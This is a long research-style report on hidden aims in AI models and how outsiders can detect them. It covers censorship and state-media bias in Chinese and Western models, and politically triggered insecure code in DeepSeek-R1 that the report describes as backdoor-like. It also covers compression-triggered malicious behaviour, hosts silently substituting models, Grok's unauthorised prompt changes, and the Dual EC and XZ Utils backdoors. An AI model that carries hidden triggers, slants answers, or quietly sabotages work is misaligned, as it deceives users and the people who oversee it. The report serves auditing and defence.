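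A public draw also helps less after pretraining. It cannot replace the initial weights when a project fine-tunes an existing model. Choi and colleagues' method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data is generated during training. In the railway case, the model would learn the same bias from the contractor's tainted assessments whichever seed the beacon produced.

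## State influence found in openly released models

Researchers planted the aims in most of the experiments described so far. In models that companies have released, outsiders have mainly found that Chinese models refuse many political questions or repeat the Chinese government's position, which is easier to see than a hidden aim. Some American models also give answers that suit authoritarian states.

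A model may behave this way because its developer is following published content rules, because it absorbed a bias from its training text, or because someone secretly trained it to serve a state. Only secret training counts as planting a hidden aim, but in all three cases users can get a slanted answer without knowing why.

China publishes its content rules for AI services. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require these services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Providers of services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before release.

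### Political refusals in Chinese models

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused at most 2.8% of the time.

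Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

The Chinese models refused less often in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If Chinese training text were the main cause, the Chinese models should have refused far less often in English. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which makes weaker technology or different customers an unlikely explanation. That result is weaker evidence against the training data explanation, because censors have removed many of the same sensitive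 subjects from the Chinese internet.

ChatGLM refused least often among the Chinese models and was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. This fits the view that the rules increased refusals, but the evidence is a single model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain the difference.

Pan and Xu accessed models through programming interfaces, where a separate filter might have blocked some answers. Because DeepSeek-R1 has open weights, other researchers could run it without such a filter. *R1dacted* (2025) reports more than 10,000 prompts that a locally run copy censored, so at least some of the censorship is in the weights.

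The American security company CrowdStrike found even clearer evidence of deliberate training. When its researchers asked R1 to write software for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, the model refused 45% of the time. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 often wrote a detailed plan in its private reasoning and then replied that it could not help. Missing training data cannot explain those refusals, since the model had already worked out how to do the task.

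The effect is also specific to China. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares R1's answers with those of mostly Western models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China and 100 about subjects sensitive in the United States. R1 stood out only on the Chinese subjects. A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not stand out on either set, which shows that results can depend heavily on the version tested.

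Published rules therefore best explain the refusals, with no need to assume a secret plan. But the effects extend to topics where users would not expect them. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* cites a study that found Communist Party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism.

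Counting refusals also misses part of the censorship. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), 23% of political answers in Chinese avoided the request without openly refusing it, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar shift away from open refusal in models that interpret images. Users who get a smooth official answer may not realize that something is missing, as they would after a refusal.

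Inspectors who have a model's weights can look for censorship without first choosing the right questions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents a method for comparing the internal activity of different models to find patterns that only one of them has. The researchers found a pattern they labelled "Chinese government alignment" in a DeepSeek-R1 model and in Alibaba's Qwen3. They tested it by strengthening and weakening it while the models answered 30 neutrally worded questions about subjects such as Tibet and Tiananmen Square. The result is encouraging because reading a model's internals did little to help auditors in the AuditBench experiments. However, the researchers were looking for a broad tendency that nobody had trained the models to deny.

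### The US government's evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Its censorship test had 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI concluded that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

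TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. Even in Chinese, most of DeepSeek's answers did not repeat the party line.

CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in November 2025. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, roughly as many as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its questions since the DeepSeek report, so the 26% is not comparable to DeepSeek's earlier 12%.

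The difference between languages has at least two plausible explanations. Moonshot may have applied the content rules mainly to Chinese, because the regulator cares most about Chinese-speaking users, or the model may have learned from more state media in Chinese than in English. CAISI's scores do not show which explanation is right, though a search of the training data might. A buyer who tested Kimi only in Spanish would have found almost no state influence.

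CAISI is not neutral. Its instructions include looking for "malign foreign influence" in rivals' AI, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the DeepSeek report to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Sceptics in any country can check CAISI's work by downloading the weights and testing the same models. They may need to run their own tests, because CAISI's published evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 covered capability and cost but not censorship.

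### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

CrowdStrike also tested whether political words affect non-political work. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and a system prompt describing R1 as an assistant that generates code. They ran every task five times in each of 121 settings, one with nothing added and the others with added phrases such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet". This gave 30,250 answers per model. Another AI model rated how vulnerable the code was to attack. On 85 answers that a person also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

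When nothing was added to the prompt, 19% of the programs R1 wrote were vulnerable. Lawfare reports a rate of 16% for one of the Western open models that CrowdStrike tested. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the system prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also found that R1's code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Falun Gong or Uyghurs.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence on its own than it looks. Each setting produced 250 answers, and if the baseline rests on the same number, the difference is about 2.2 standard errors:

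z = (0.272 − 0.19) / √(2 × 0.231 × 0.769 / 250) ≈ 2.2

Here 0.231 is the average of the two rates. If none of the phrases had any effect, an increase at least this large would still occur by chance about 1.5% of the time, or about twice in 120 settings. But chance increases would be unlikely to fall on Tibet, Falun Gong and Uyghurs in particular, so the overall pattern is more convincing than the headline number.

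This looks much more like a backdoor than the refusals do. Users get a working program with no sign that it is less secure than usual, and an ordinary test without the sensitive words would miss the problem. Yet CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage code. It finds it more plausible that political training led R1 to associate these groups with something bad, and that this association then affected its behaviour more generally. Such an accident is believable because, in Ye and colleagues' experiments, training data had effects unrelated to its apparent subject.

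Tests of the published weights revealed the effect but cannot show whether anyone intended it. An inspector would need the post-training data, which DeepSeek has withheld, to look for examples of insecure programs written for Tibetan or Uyghur customers.

### State influence in Western models

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced how a state can influence models that it neither builds nor regulates. They searched CulturaX, an openly published collection of web text for training language models, for passages that matched news the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

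Researchers further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on state media documents. After only 6,400 documents, when questioned in Chinese, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. The experiment shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but not how much it has shifted those of commercial models, which are trained on the same kind of text mixed with far more text from other sources.

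Waight and colleagues could not repeat the experiment on closed commercial models, so they compared those models' answers in two languages. Nine human raters, who did not know which language an answer came from, judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. The difference does not prove that state media caused the bias, but across 37 countries, models also favoured governments more in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The original tests date from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer models completed distinctive state media phrases more often than the older ones.

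Inherited bias is the best explanation for this influence, which can occur without an agent inside an AI company. A government that controls its press changes the text models are trained on by publishing. It may publish to persuade its own citizens, to influence models abroad, or both, and the text would look the same in each case.

Western models also refuse some political requests. In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions about online speech, tested ten models, eight of them American. Its report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), found that the models refused 34% of requests for flyers and satirical poems about the authorities in five countries that punish criticism, including China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, compared with 14% for five freer places. The researchers wrote every request in English and sent it from Australia,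 so the restrictive countries' laws did not apply to the person asking.

The models varied widely in what they refused. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’…*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick did the same. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material about any country.

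The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the cause. The behaviour may come from training text about these countries' laws, from training to avoid legal and physical risks, or from deliberate restrictions. The models' own explanations don't help identify the cause, because some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders and then wrote the same flyer about Trump. Osmonbekov adds that neither study shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies.

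Chinese models refused far more often than American ones when both were asked the same factual questions. The Oversight Board's 34% is a poor comparison for DeepSeek's 36% in Pan and Xu's test, because asking for a protest flyer is different from asking who Liu Xiaobo was. Still, an inspector who checked only Chinese models for state influence would miss some of it.

### Retraining the models

Because DeepSeek published R1's weights, other companies could try to correct it without permission. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained it to remove Communist Party censorship and published the result as R1 1776. Microsoft made its own version, MAI-DS-R1, using about 350,000 examples in many languages on subjects where R1 was biased, plus 110,000 examples about safety. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* compares all three models on 3,300 prompts about censored subjects in 11 languages:

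| | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered without censorship | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| How well the answers addressed the question, from 0 to 4 | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| School mathematics problems solved in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |

Both companies removed nearly all of the refusals, and Microsoft's model failed on only about 23 of the 3,300 prompts. But R1 1776 scored much lower for answer quality and had become worse at mathematics in Chinese, so its low refusal rate overstates how well Perplexity repaired it. Microsoft also designed the test for its own product and acknowledges that biases from the original model may remain. Its published results do not cover whether mentioning Tibet still makes the model's code less secure.

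Compressing a model can undo a successful correction. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compares two versions of a smaller Perplexity model with 70 billion weights. The full version stored each weight in 16 bits, and the other was compressed to 8 bits to make it cheaper to run. The compressed version refused to discuss ten groups of topics, including Tiananmen Square, that the full version discussed freely. A likely reason is that retraining had changed many weights only slightly, and the coarser rounding erased some of those changes. Perplexity had tested the full version but was serving the compressed one to customers. It fixed the problem in April 2025.

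*Refusal Steering* (2025) describes a way to reduce political refusals in a Qwen model by adjusting its internal activity while it runs, instead of changing its weights through retraining. Developers can also use a Chinese model's answers to train a different model, a process called distillation. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the AI company CTGT did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash and that the new model did not inherit the censorship. CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts.

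*R1dacted* found that other models trained on R1's answers inherited its censorship imperfectly, and CrowdStrike saw the insecure-code effect in a distilled model too, often more strongly. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. It also sells distilled models, although it says those it ships are not based on Chinese models.

These corrections worked because outsiders already knew what to correct. A refusal is easy to recognise, and anyone who follows Chinese politics can list the forbidden subjects and write better answers. Donaghy and colleagues point out that other preferences may be almost impossible to detect until someone tests the field they affect. In the railway case, engineers could hardly write corrective examples until somebody noticed that the model exaggerated the faults in foreign bids. The Chinese models may have no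 such bias, and Albergotti notes that nobody has produced solid evidence for officials' fear of hidden security backdoors in them. But the studies of political censorship were not designed to detect a bias like the one in the railway case.

### Rakuten AI 3.0

Published files can also reveal where a model came from. On 17 March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, a model with about 700 billion weights that it described as Japan's largest. Geniac, a government programme to develop Japanese AI, paid part of the cost. In its announcement, Rakuten (2026) credited "the best from the open source community" along with its own data and research, but did not name the model it had started from.

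Rakuten released the weights the same day, together with a configuration file, which tells software how to assemble and run the model. Within a day, according to the technology site Kocpc, users had found the term "deepseek_v3" in that file, showing that the model was built on DeepSeek V3. Coinlive reports that the model's size and the length of text it could handle also matched DeepSeek V3. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that other national projects were also built on a Chinese model, Qwen, including those of Abeja, another Japanese company in the Geniac programme, and the makers of Singapore's Sea-Lion.

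The discovery took almost no skill, but customers of a closed service could not have made it. A more careful company could have renamed the field, and inspectors would then have had to compare the weights with those of known models. That comparison takes more work but is harder to evade, because ordinary fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their original values.

The configuration file identified the design but could not show whether any effects of DeepSeek's political training remained after Rakuten's own training. To find out, someone would have to ask Rakuten's model the kinds of questions that Pan and Xu asked, preferably in Japanese as well as Chinese.

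## Whether the service people use is the published system

Findings from inspecting published weights apply to a service only if the service runs those weights and adds nothing that changes the answers. Most people never run a model themselves, but use a website, an app, or software that sends requests to a programming interface (API). A company then returns the text from machines they can't see.

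That company can add a system prompt, train its own copy further, or compress the weights to save memory. Compression caused Perplexity's corrected model to refuse political questions again. The company can also put filters around the model or send some requests to a cheaper one, and it can change any of this overnight without telling its customers. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial gateways, which resell many companies' models through one interface. It found silent substitutions of one model for another, and conversations in which the service had lost earlier information.

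Even the operator sometimes misses an accidental change. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. Nobody detected them for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. A customer is even less likely to notice a small change that someone made on purpose.

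### Grok's system prompt

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on Elon Musk's social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the change bypassed xAI's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

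xAI responded by promising to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, to stop employees from editing them without review, and to have staff watch for incidents around the clock.

In July Grok posted antisemitic messages. A post on Grok's account attributed them to several lines in the prompt, including one telling it not to be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports that he looked for that line in the history of the published prompts and did not find it. xAI was copying its prompts to the public page by hand, and Willison advised it to update the page automatically whenever a new prompt went into use. Anyone who relied on the public page would have missed this instruction, whether xAI forgot to post it or chose not to.

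The Decoder points out that the system prompt also had no instruction for Grok 4 to look up Musk's opinions, which users noticed it doing that same month. xAI then added an instruction that answers should come from Grok's "independent analysis", and published the change. Even a complete and current prompt would not have revealed this behaviour, because it came from elsewhere in the system.

xAI nevertheless disclosed more than most of its competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that it regularly released the full prompts for its Grok products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their leading systems. Anthropic published the prompts for its chat service, but they do not apply to its API.

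Bills can show that a provider has added text to a request, because providers charge for every word fragment the model reads. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked many models for the date. The bill for GPT-4o showed 12 fragments of input, and the bill for Grok 4.7 showed 1,247. Models divide text differently, but not by that much, so something was adding roughly 1,235 fragments to the question. On later requests, most of these fragments came from a cache, which means the text was the same each time. Parikh could not see the added text. The requests went through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards them to many providers. OpenRouter could in principle have added the text, although it added little or nothing to the GPT-4o request. xAI describes its public collection of prompts as those for its chat assistant and its bot on X, so API customers can't assume that the collection covers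 the service they use.

In 2026 users of Grok Build, xAI's programming tool, found that it could upload an entire folder from their computers to the company's servers. One user reported seeing it take passwords and private documents. Willison reports in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that xAI disabled the feature and then released the tool's source code. Users had discovered the problem from what the program did, before they could read its code.

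### X's recommendation code

On 31 March 2023, Musk's company X, then called Twitter, also released parts of the code for the system that chooses which posts people see. Robison (2023), in *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest' and akin to misinformation*, reports critics' complaint that the release lacked vital data. The missing data matters because the code does not directly specify how to rank posts, as the Knight First Amendment Institute explains. Models learn that from records of what users engaged with, and Twitter released neither the models nor the records. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, noted that key settings and the lists of features were missing too.

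Outsiders did learn that the code multiplied the scores of users with verified status, which Twitter was selling. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* describes a file from that time that listed about −369 for a post that someone reported and +75 for a reply that drew a response from the original author.

In January 2026 Musk promised to publish all the code that decides which posts and advertisements X recommends, and to repeat this every four weeks with notes for developers. PPC Land (2026) describes the 20 January release as the complete source code. A user quoted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC said it left out the specific scores given in 2023, the model's weights and any account of the training data. Researchers in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) conclude that the release does little to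 help anyone understand how X works.

The system had also become harder to read. The 2023 version had hundreds of hand-designed features, while a further release in May 2026 consisted mainly of one large learned model. As a model learns more of the ranking, the surrounding code reveals less about how the ranking works, even if the company publishes every line.

To check that X runs what it publishes, an outsider would have to feed one user's history and the available posts into the released system, then compare the result with the feed X showed that user. The January files lacked the weights and settings needed to do this, so outsiders could study the design but could not confirm that X was using it or find out whether the model favoured particular accounts.

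### Running the weights oneself

In the railway case, the transport ministry could avoid using its hosting company. It would download the consortium's files, compute their hash and compare it with the one the consortium had published. It would then load the weights on its own machines, with a system prompt its own staff had written. The model would stay the same until the ministry replaced it.

This requires hardware that a ministry can afford but most individuals cannot. At two bytes per weight, the larger Apertus model takes up 140 gigabytes of memory, and Marin's model with 535 billion weights takes up more than a terabyte.

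Many people therefore download compressed copies made by volunteers, and have to trust them. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites research showing that an attacker can prepare a model so that compressing it triggers malicious behaviour, even when the volunteer is honest. An inspector who tested only the full version could miss this, so the ministry should test the exact files it intends to run.

It would no longer need to trust a host, but it would still depend on the chip maker and on the developers of the software that runs the model. The ready-made program they supply may differ from its public source code.

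### Comparing a service's answers with the published model

Users who depend on a host can compare its answers with those of the published weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. Because models choose words partly at random, a single answer proves little. The auditor sends the same 25 prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, collecting about ten answers per prompt from each. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character. The auditor then calculates

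D = (average similarity among the host's answers) + (average similarity among the trusted copy's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If the host is running the same model as the trusted copy, an answer from one resembles an answer from the other about as much as two answers from the same source resemble each other, so D is close to zero. The auditor estimates how large D can get by chance by comparing sets of answers that all came from the trusted copy.

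In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's services failed and all of Together AI's passed. Liang, a co-author of the study, co-founded Together AI, which did not see the results before publication.

| Measurement | Services tested | Result |
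|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, summer 2024 | 31 services offering Llama models | 11 (35%) differed from Meta's weights |
| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models* | 24 services from three unofficial resellers | 11 (46%) failed an identity check |
| Parikh, October 2026 | 96 services offering 13 open models | 4 (4%) did not match the model they named; 22 (23%) differed from other hosts of the same model |

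The 35% and 4% figures come from tests that measure different things, so the drop doesn't show that hosts have become more honest. Gao and colleagues looked for any change in the answers, including changes caused by compression. Parikh asked for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell" and worked out which of 94 known models was most likely to have given them. A slightly altered model would still match its own name. Parikh's 23% is more like the 2024 figure, although it compares hosts with each other. Zhang and colleagues chose resellers that serve people shut out of the official services, and they don't extend their result to other sellers.

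Few of these differences amount to fraud. One of Parikh's four mismatches probably arose because the model's reasoning mode was switched off, and two remain unexplained. In the fourth, a model was sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but its responses identified it as Google's Gemma 4, and the word counts on its bills matched Gemma's exactly. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release. The service disappeared from OpenRouter within days.

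Researchers have tried to avoid accusing honest hosts. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentProv* that when a host only adds a system prompt, the test by Gao and colleagues wrongly reports a different model 67% of the time. Their alternative offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three email programs, and records which it picks. Added prompts rarely change that choice, and the false alarm rate falls to 7%. But an added prompt can carry a hidden aim, so the older test's false alarms may be more useful to someone looking for one.

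A host could also use the wrong model for only some requests. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, score how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it:

z = Σ(sᵢ − Hᵢ) / √(Σσᵢ²)

Here sᵢ is the surprise of the i-th word fragment, −ln p, while Hᵢ and σᵢ² are the average and variance of the surprise the model itself would expect at that point. The test first adjusts for how much randomness the host allows, so that a typical answer scores about zero, and then counts the answers that score above 3. A service fails if more than five to eight answers in 200 score that high, with the exact limit depending on the model and the type of request.

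When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests never detected it under the same conditions. The method wrongly flagged services that used no substitute at most 6.9% of the time. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer. With long answers, it detected that substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers.

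Outsiders can't compare a closed model with published weights, but they can watch it for changes. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to respond with either of two first words. A tiny change to the model makes one word clearly more likely, so repeating these prompts reveals unannounced updates cheaply. They tried the method on 131 services. It can't reveal an aim that was present before monitoring began.

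In the railway case, none of these tests would detect a host that changes the model's behaviour only for tenders, because they use unrelated requests, such as continuing a Wikipedia article or naming a smell. The ministry would do better to rent enough GPUs for a day, run its own past tenders through the published weights, and compare the scores with the host's. It would still have to trust whoever ran the reference copy and hope that the host didn't recognise the test. Parikh acknowledges that a host could send known audit questions to the genuine model.

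### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation is cryptographic evidence of which software or model a machine is running. It lets a user check the host's machine before sending it anything:

1. The host loads its software into a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the hardware encrypts so that the host's own operating system can't read or alter it.
2. As the software starts, the processor computes a hash of it and signs the hash. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the signature leads back to the chip's manufacturer.
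3. The GPU signs a report of its own, which *EnclaveX* (2026) says lets others verify that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip in its confidential mode.
4. The software checks the model files before loading them. In the system described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the measured software contains the expected hashes of the weights and refuses any other files.
5. The user's program checks the signatures, compares the software's hash with the one it expects, and only then sends the question through an encrypted connection.

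The user still has to know which hash to expect. If the host simply announces it, the host can approve a doctored version or give one customer different software from everyone else. A public log of approved software makes this harder. The host enters the hash of every release in a list that can only grow, and each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, as in the certificates of *Training Witnesses*. The user's program refuses to connect to a machine whose software isn't listed. The host can still approve a bad version, but only in public, where inspectors can rebuild it from its source code and compare the hashes.

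Such a log would have helped with Grok's prompt if xAI had included the prompt in the measured software. The person who changed it in May 2025 would have had to list the new version publicly before anyone's program would accept it. But if the software fetches its prompt from a database after starting, the hash stays the same even when the prompt changes. Attestation also would not have explained why Grok searched for Musk's opinions, because a machine can run exactly the approved software and still give slanted answers.

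Users also have to trust the log keeper, who could show one customer a different list from the one inspectors see. Customers and independent monitors have to compare the latest hash in their copies of the list to catch this.

The chip maker is harder to check. Anyone who controls its signing keys could vouch for a machine that protects nothing. The main suppliers of this technology are Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, all American, so a consortium of six countries that relied on it would depend on companies in a single country. Users also still depend partly on the operator. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls the trust model "nuanced" and describes the commercial products as collaborations between chip makers and cloud companies.

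Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. The same survey reports a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion. Availability is the larger problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon rent out protected machines but do not offer this protection through their own model interfaces, and that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any such protection. It estimates that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it.

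## Hidden aims in open standards and open-source software

Open AI projects are too new to show how well they resist a determined state or company, but open software and open standards have a longer record. Their users have often relied on the "many eyes" argument that if anyone can read a program or standard, someone will notice what is wrong with it.

Two well-documented cases test this argument. Dual EC DRBG was a published method for generating random numbers. American and international standards bodies adopted it, although it probably contained a backdoor for a US intelligence agency. XZ Utils is a free compression program. Someone calling themselves Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the trust of the volunteer who ran the project, then used that trust to distribute a backdoor.

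### How Dual EC could hide a key

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make the keys that encrypt messages. A generator such as Dual EC keeps a secret number, called its state. At each step it computes an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. When a web server sets up a secure connection, for example, it sends some of these outputs openly and uses others to make secret keys. Anyone who could work out the state from a public output could predict the keys.

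Dual EC does its calculations with points on a curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards to the number. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. If the state is s, the generator takes its output from s × Q and its next state from s × P. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number d for which P = d × Q. Then

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

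Anyone who knows d can multiply one output by d to get the generator's next state, and then predict every later output. The generator cuts 16 bits off each output, but this leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try.

A number d that links the two points always exists, but nobody can tell from the points whether anyone knows it. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe an experiment in which they and others put points with a known d into widely used security software. With a cluster of 16 processors, they could recover the state in under three seconds for one version of RSA Security's software and in about an hour for another.

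### Nine years of warnings

The points used in Dual EC came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards institutes, had a draft standard on random numbers that did not include Dual EC. Nineteen of the 24 countries that voted approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC with the NSA's points. ISO published a standard with Dual EC in 2005. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did the same in June 2006, and X9, an American committee for the financial industry, did so in 2007.

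Some of the people involved had doubts early on. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked a colleague on the project where Q came from. The colleague replied that Q was in essence the public half of a key pair, that the NSA had rejected a more neutral way of generating it, and that he was not allowed to discuss that alternative publicly. By January 2005 two participants in X9 had worked out the possible backdoor, and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to the committee that year.

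In 2006 researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that Dual EC's outputs were not quite random. NIST could have corrected this by discarding more of each output, which would also have made the backdoor impractical. The NSA maintained that the correction was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this, according to the computer scientist Edward Felten's account in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology.

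Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow disclosed the possible backdoor at a cryptography conference in August 2007. NIST responded that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number, or ever would, and kept Dual EC in the standard. Users could generate their own points, but NIST advised against it, and products had to use the original points to get government certification.

Nothing changed until September 2013, when newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had a programme to weaken cryptographic standards. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual EC, and it later removed the method from the draft of a revised standard (NIST, 2014). By then more than 50 certified products or components included Dual EC. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make it the default in one of these products.

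The evidence for a deliberate backdoor in Dual EC is strong but indirect, since nobody has published d, the secret number needed to use it. Felten considers a backdoor "highly likely". Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, has said that the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use and that others were free to choose different points. His account does not explain why certification required the NSA's points, and Bernstein and colleagues know of no public explanation from the agency.

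### NIST's review of its mistake

NIST staff told the outside experts that they had asked themselves whether they thought there was a backdoor, when they should have asked whether a standard should include a method that could have one. Felten adds that nobody on NIST's staff then had expertise in this kind of mathematics, so NIST deferred to the NSA. Steve Lipner of Microsoft points out that the X9 drafts were available only to people who paid or subscribed, which made broad public review difficult. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, found NIST negligent but did not have enough information to decide whether it was complicit.

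Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, also blames poor records and an inward-looking editing committee that ignored or played down outside criticism. NIST's 2006 standard named two NIST employees as authors and nobody from the NSA. NIST now lists every co-author and publicly answers every public comment. It finalised its new procedures in March 2016. Kelsey doubts that such rules would be enough to prevent another Dual EC, and puts more weight on independent expertise and a change of culture.

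The railway consortium could easily end up in NIST's position. Country A has the largest signalling industry, so its partners may have nobody who can judge the procurement examples that country A's contractor supplies. The partners could publish every example and still be relying on country A's opinion of them.

### How Jia Tan took over XZ Utils

Linux systems use XZ Utils to compress files. Nearly 30,000 software packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two common versions of Linux, use it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby.

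In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) reconstructed the takeover from public records. Jia Tan offered a first small improvement on 29 October 2021. In 2022 other accounts, probably invented for the purpose, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept more help. Jia Tan gained permission to change the code that year, in December moved the project to a GitHub page they controlled, and began publishing releases. Most of their work was on documentation and translations, which earned trust without attracting much scrutiny. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 contributions by Jia Tan across several projects. Only eight of the changes to XZ Utils were malicious.

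Official status also helped Jia Tan weaken outside checks. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how Jia Tan asked Google's automated bug-testing service to switch off a feature that the backdoor later depended on. Google quickly approved the request because it came from a recognised maintainer.

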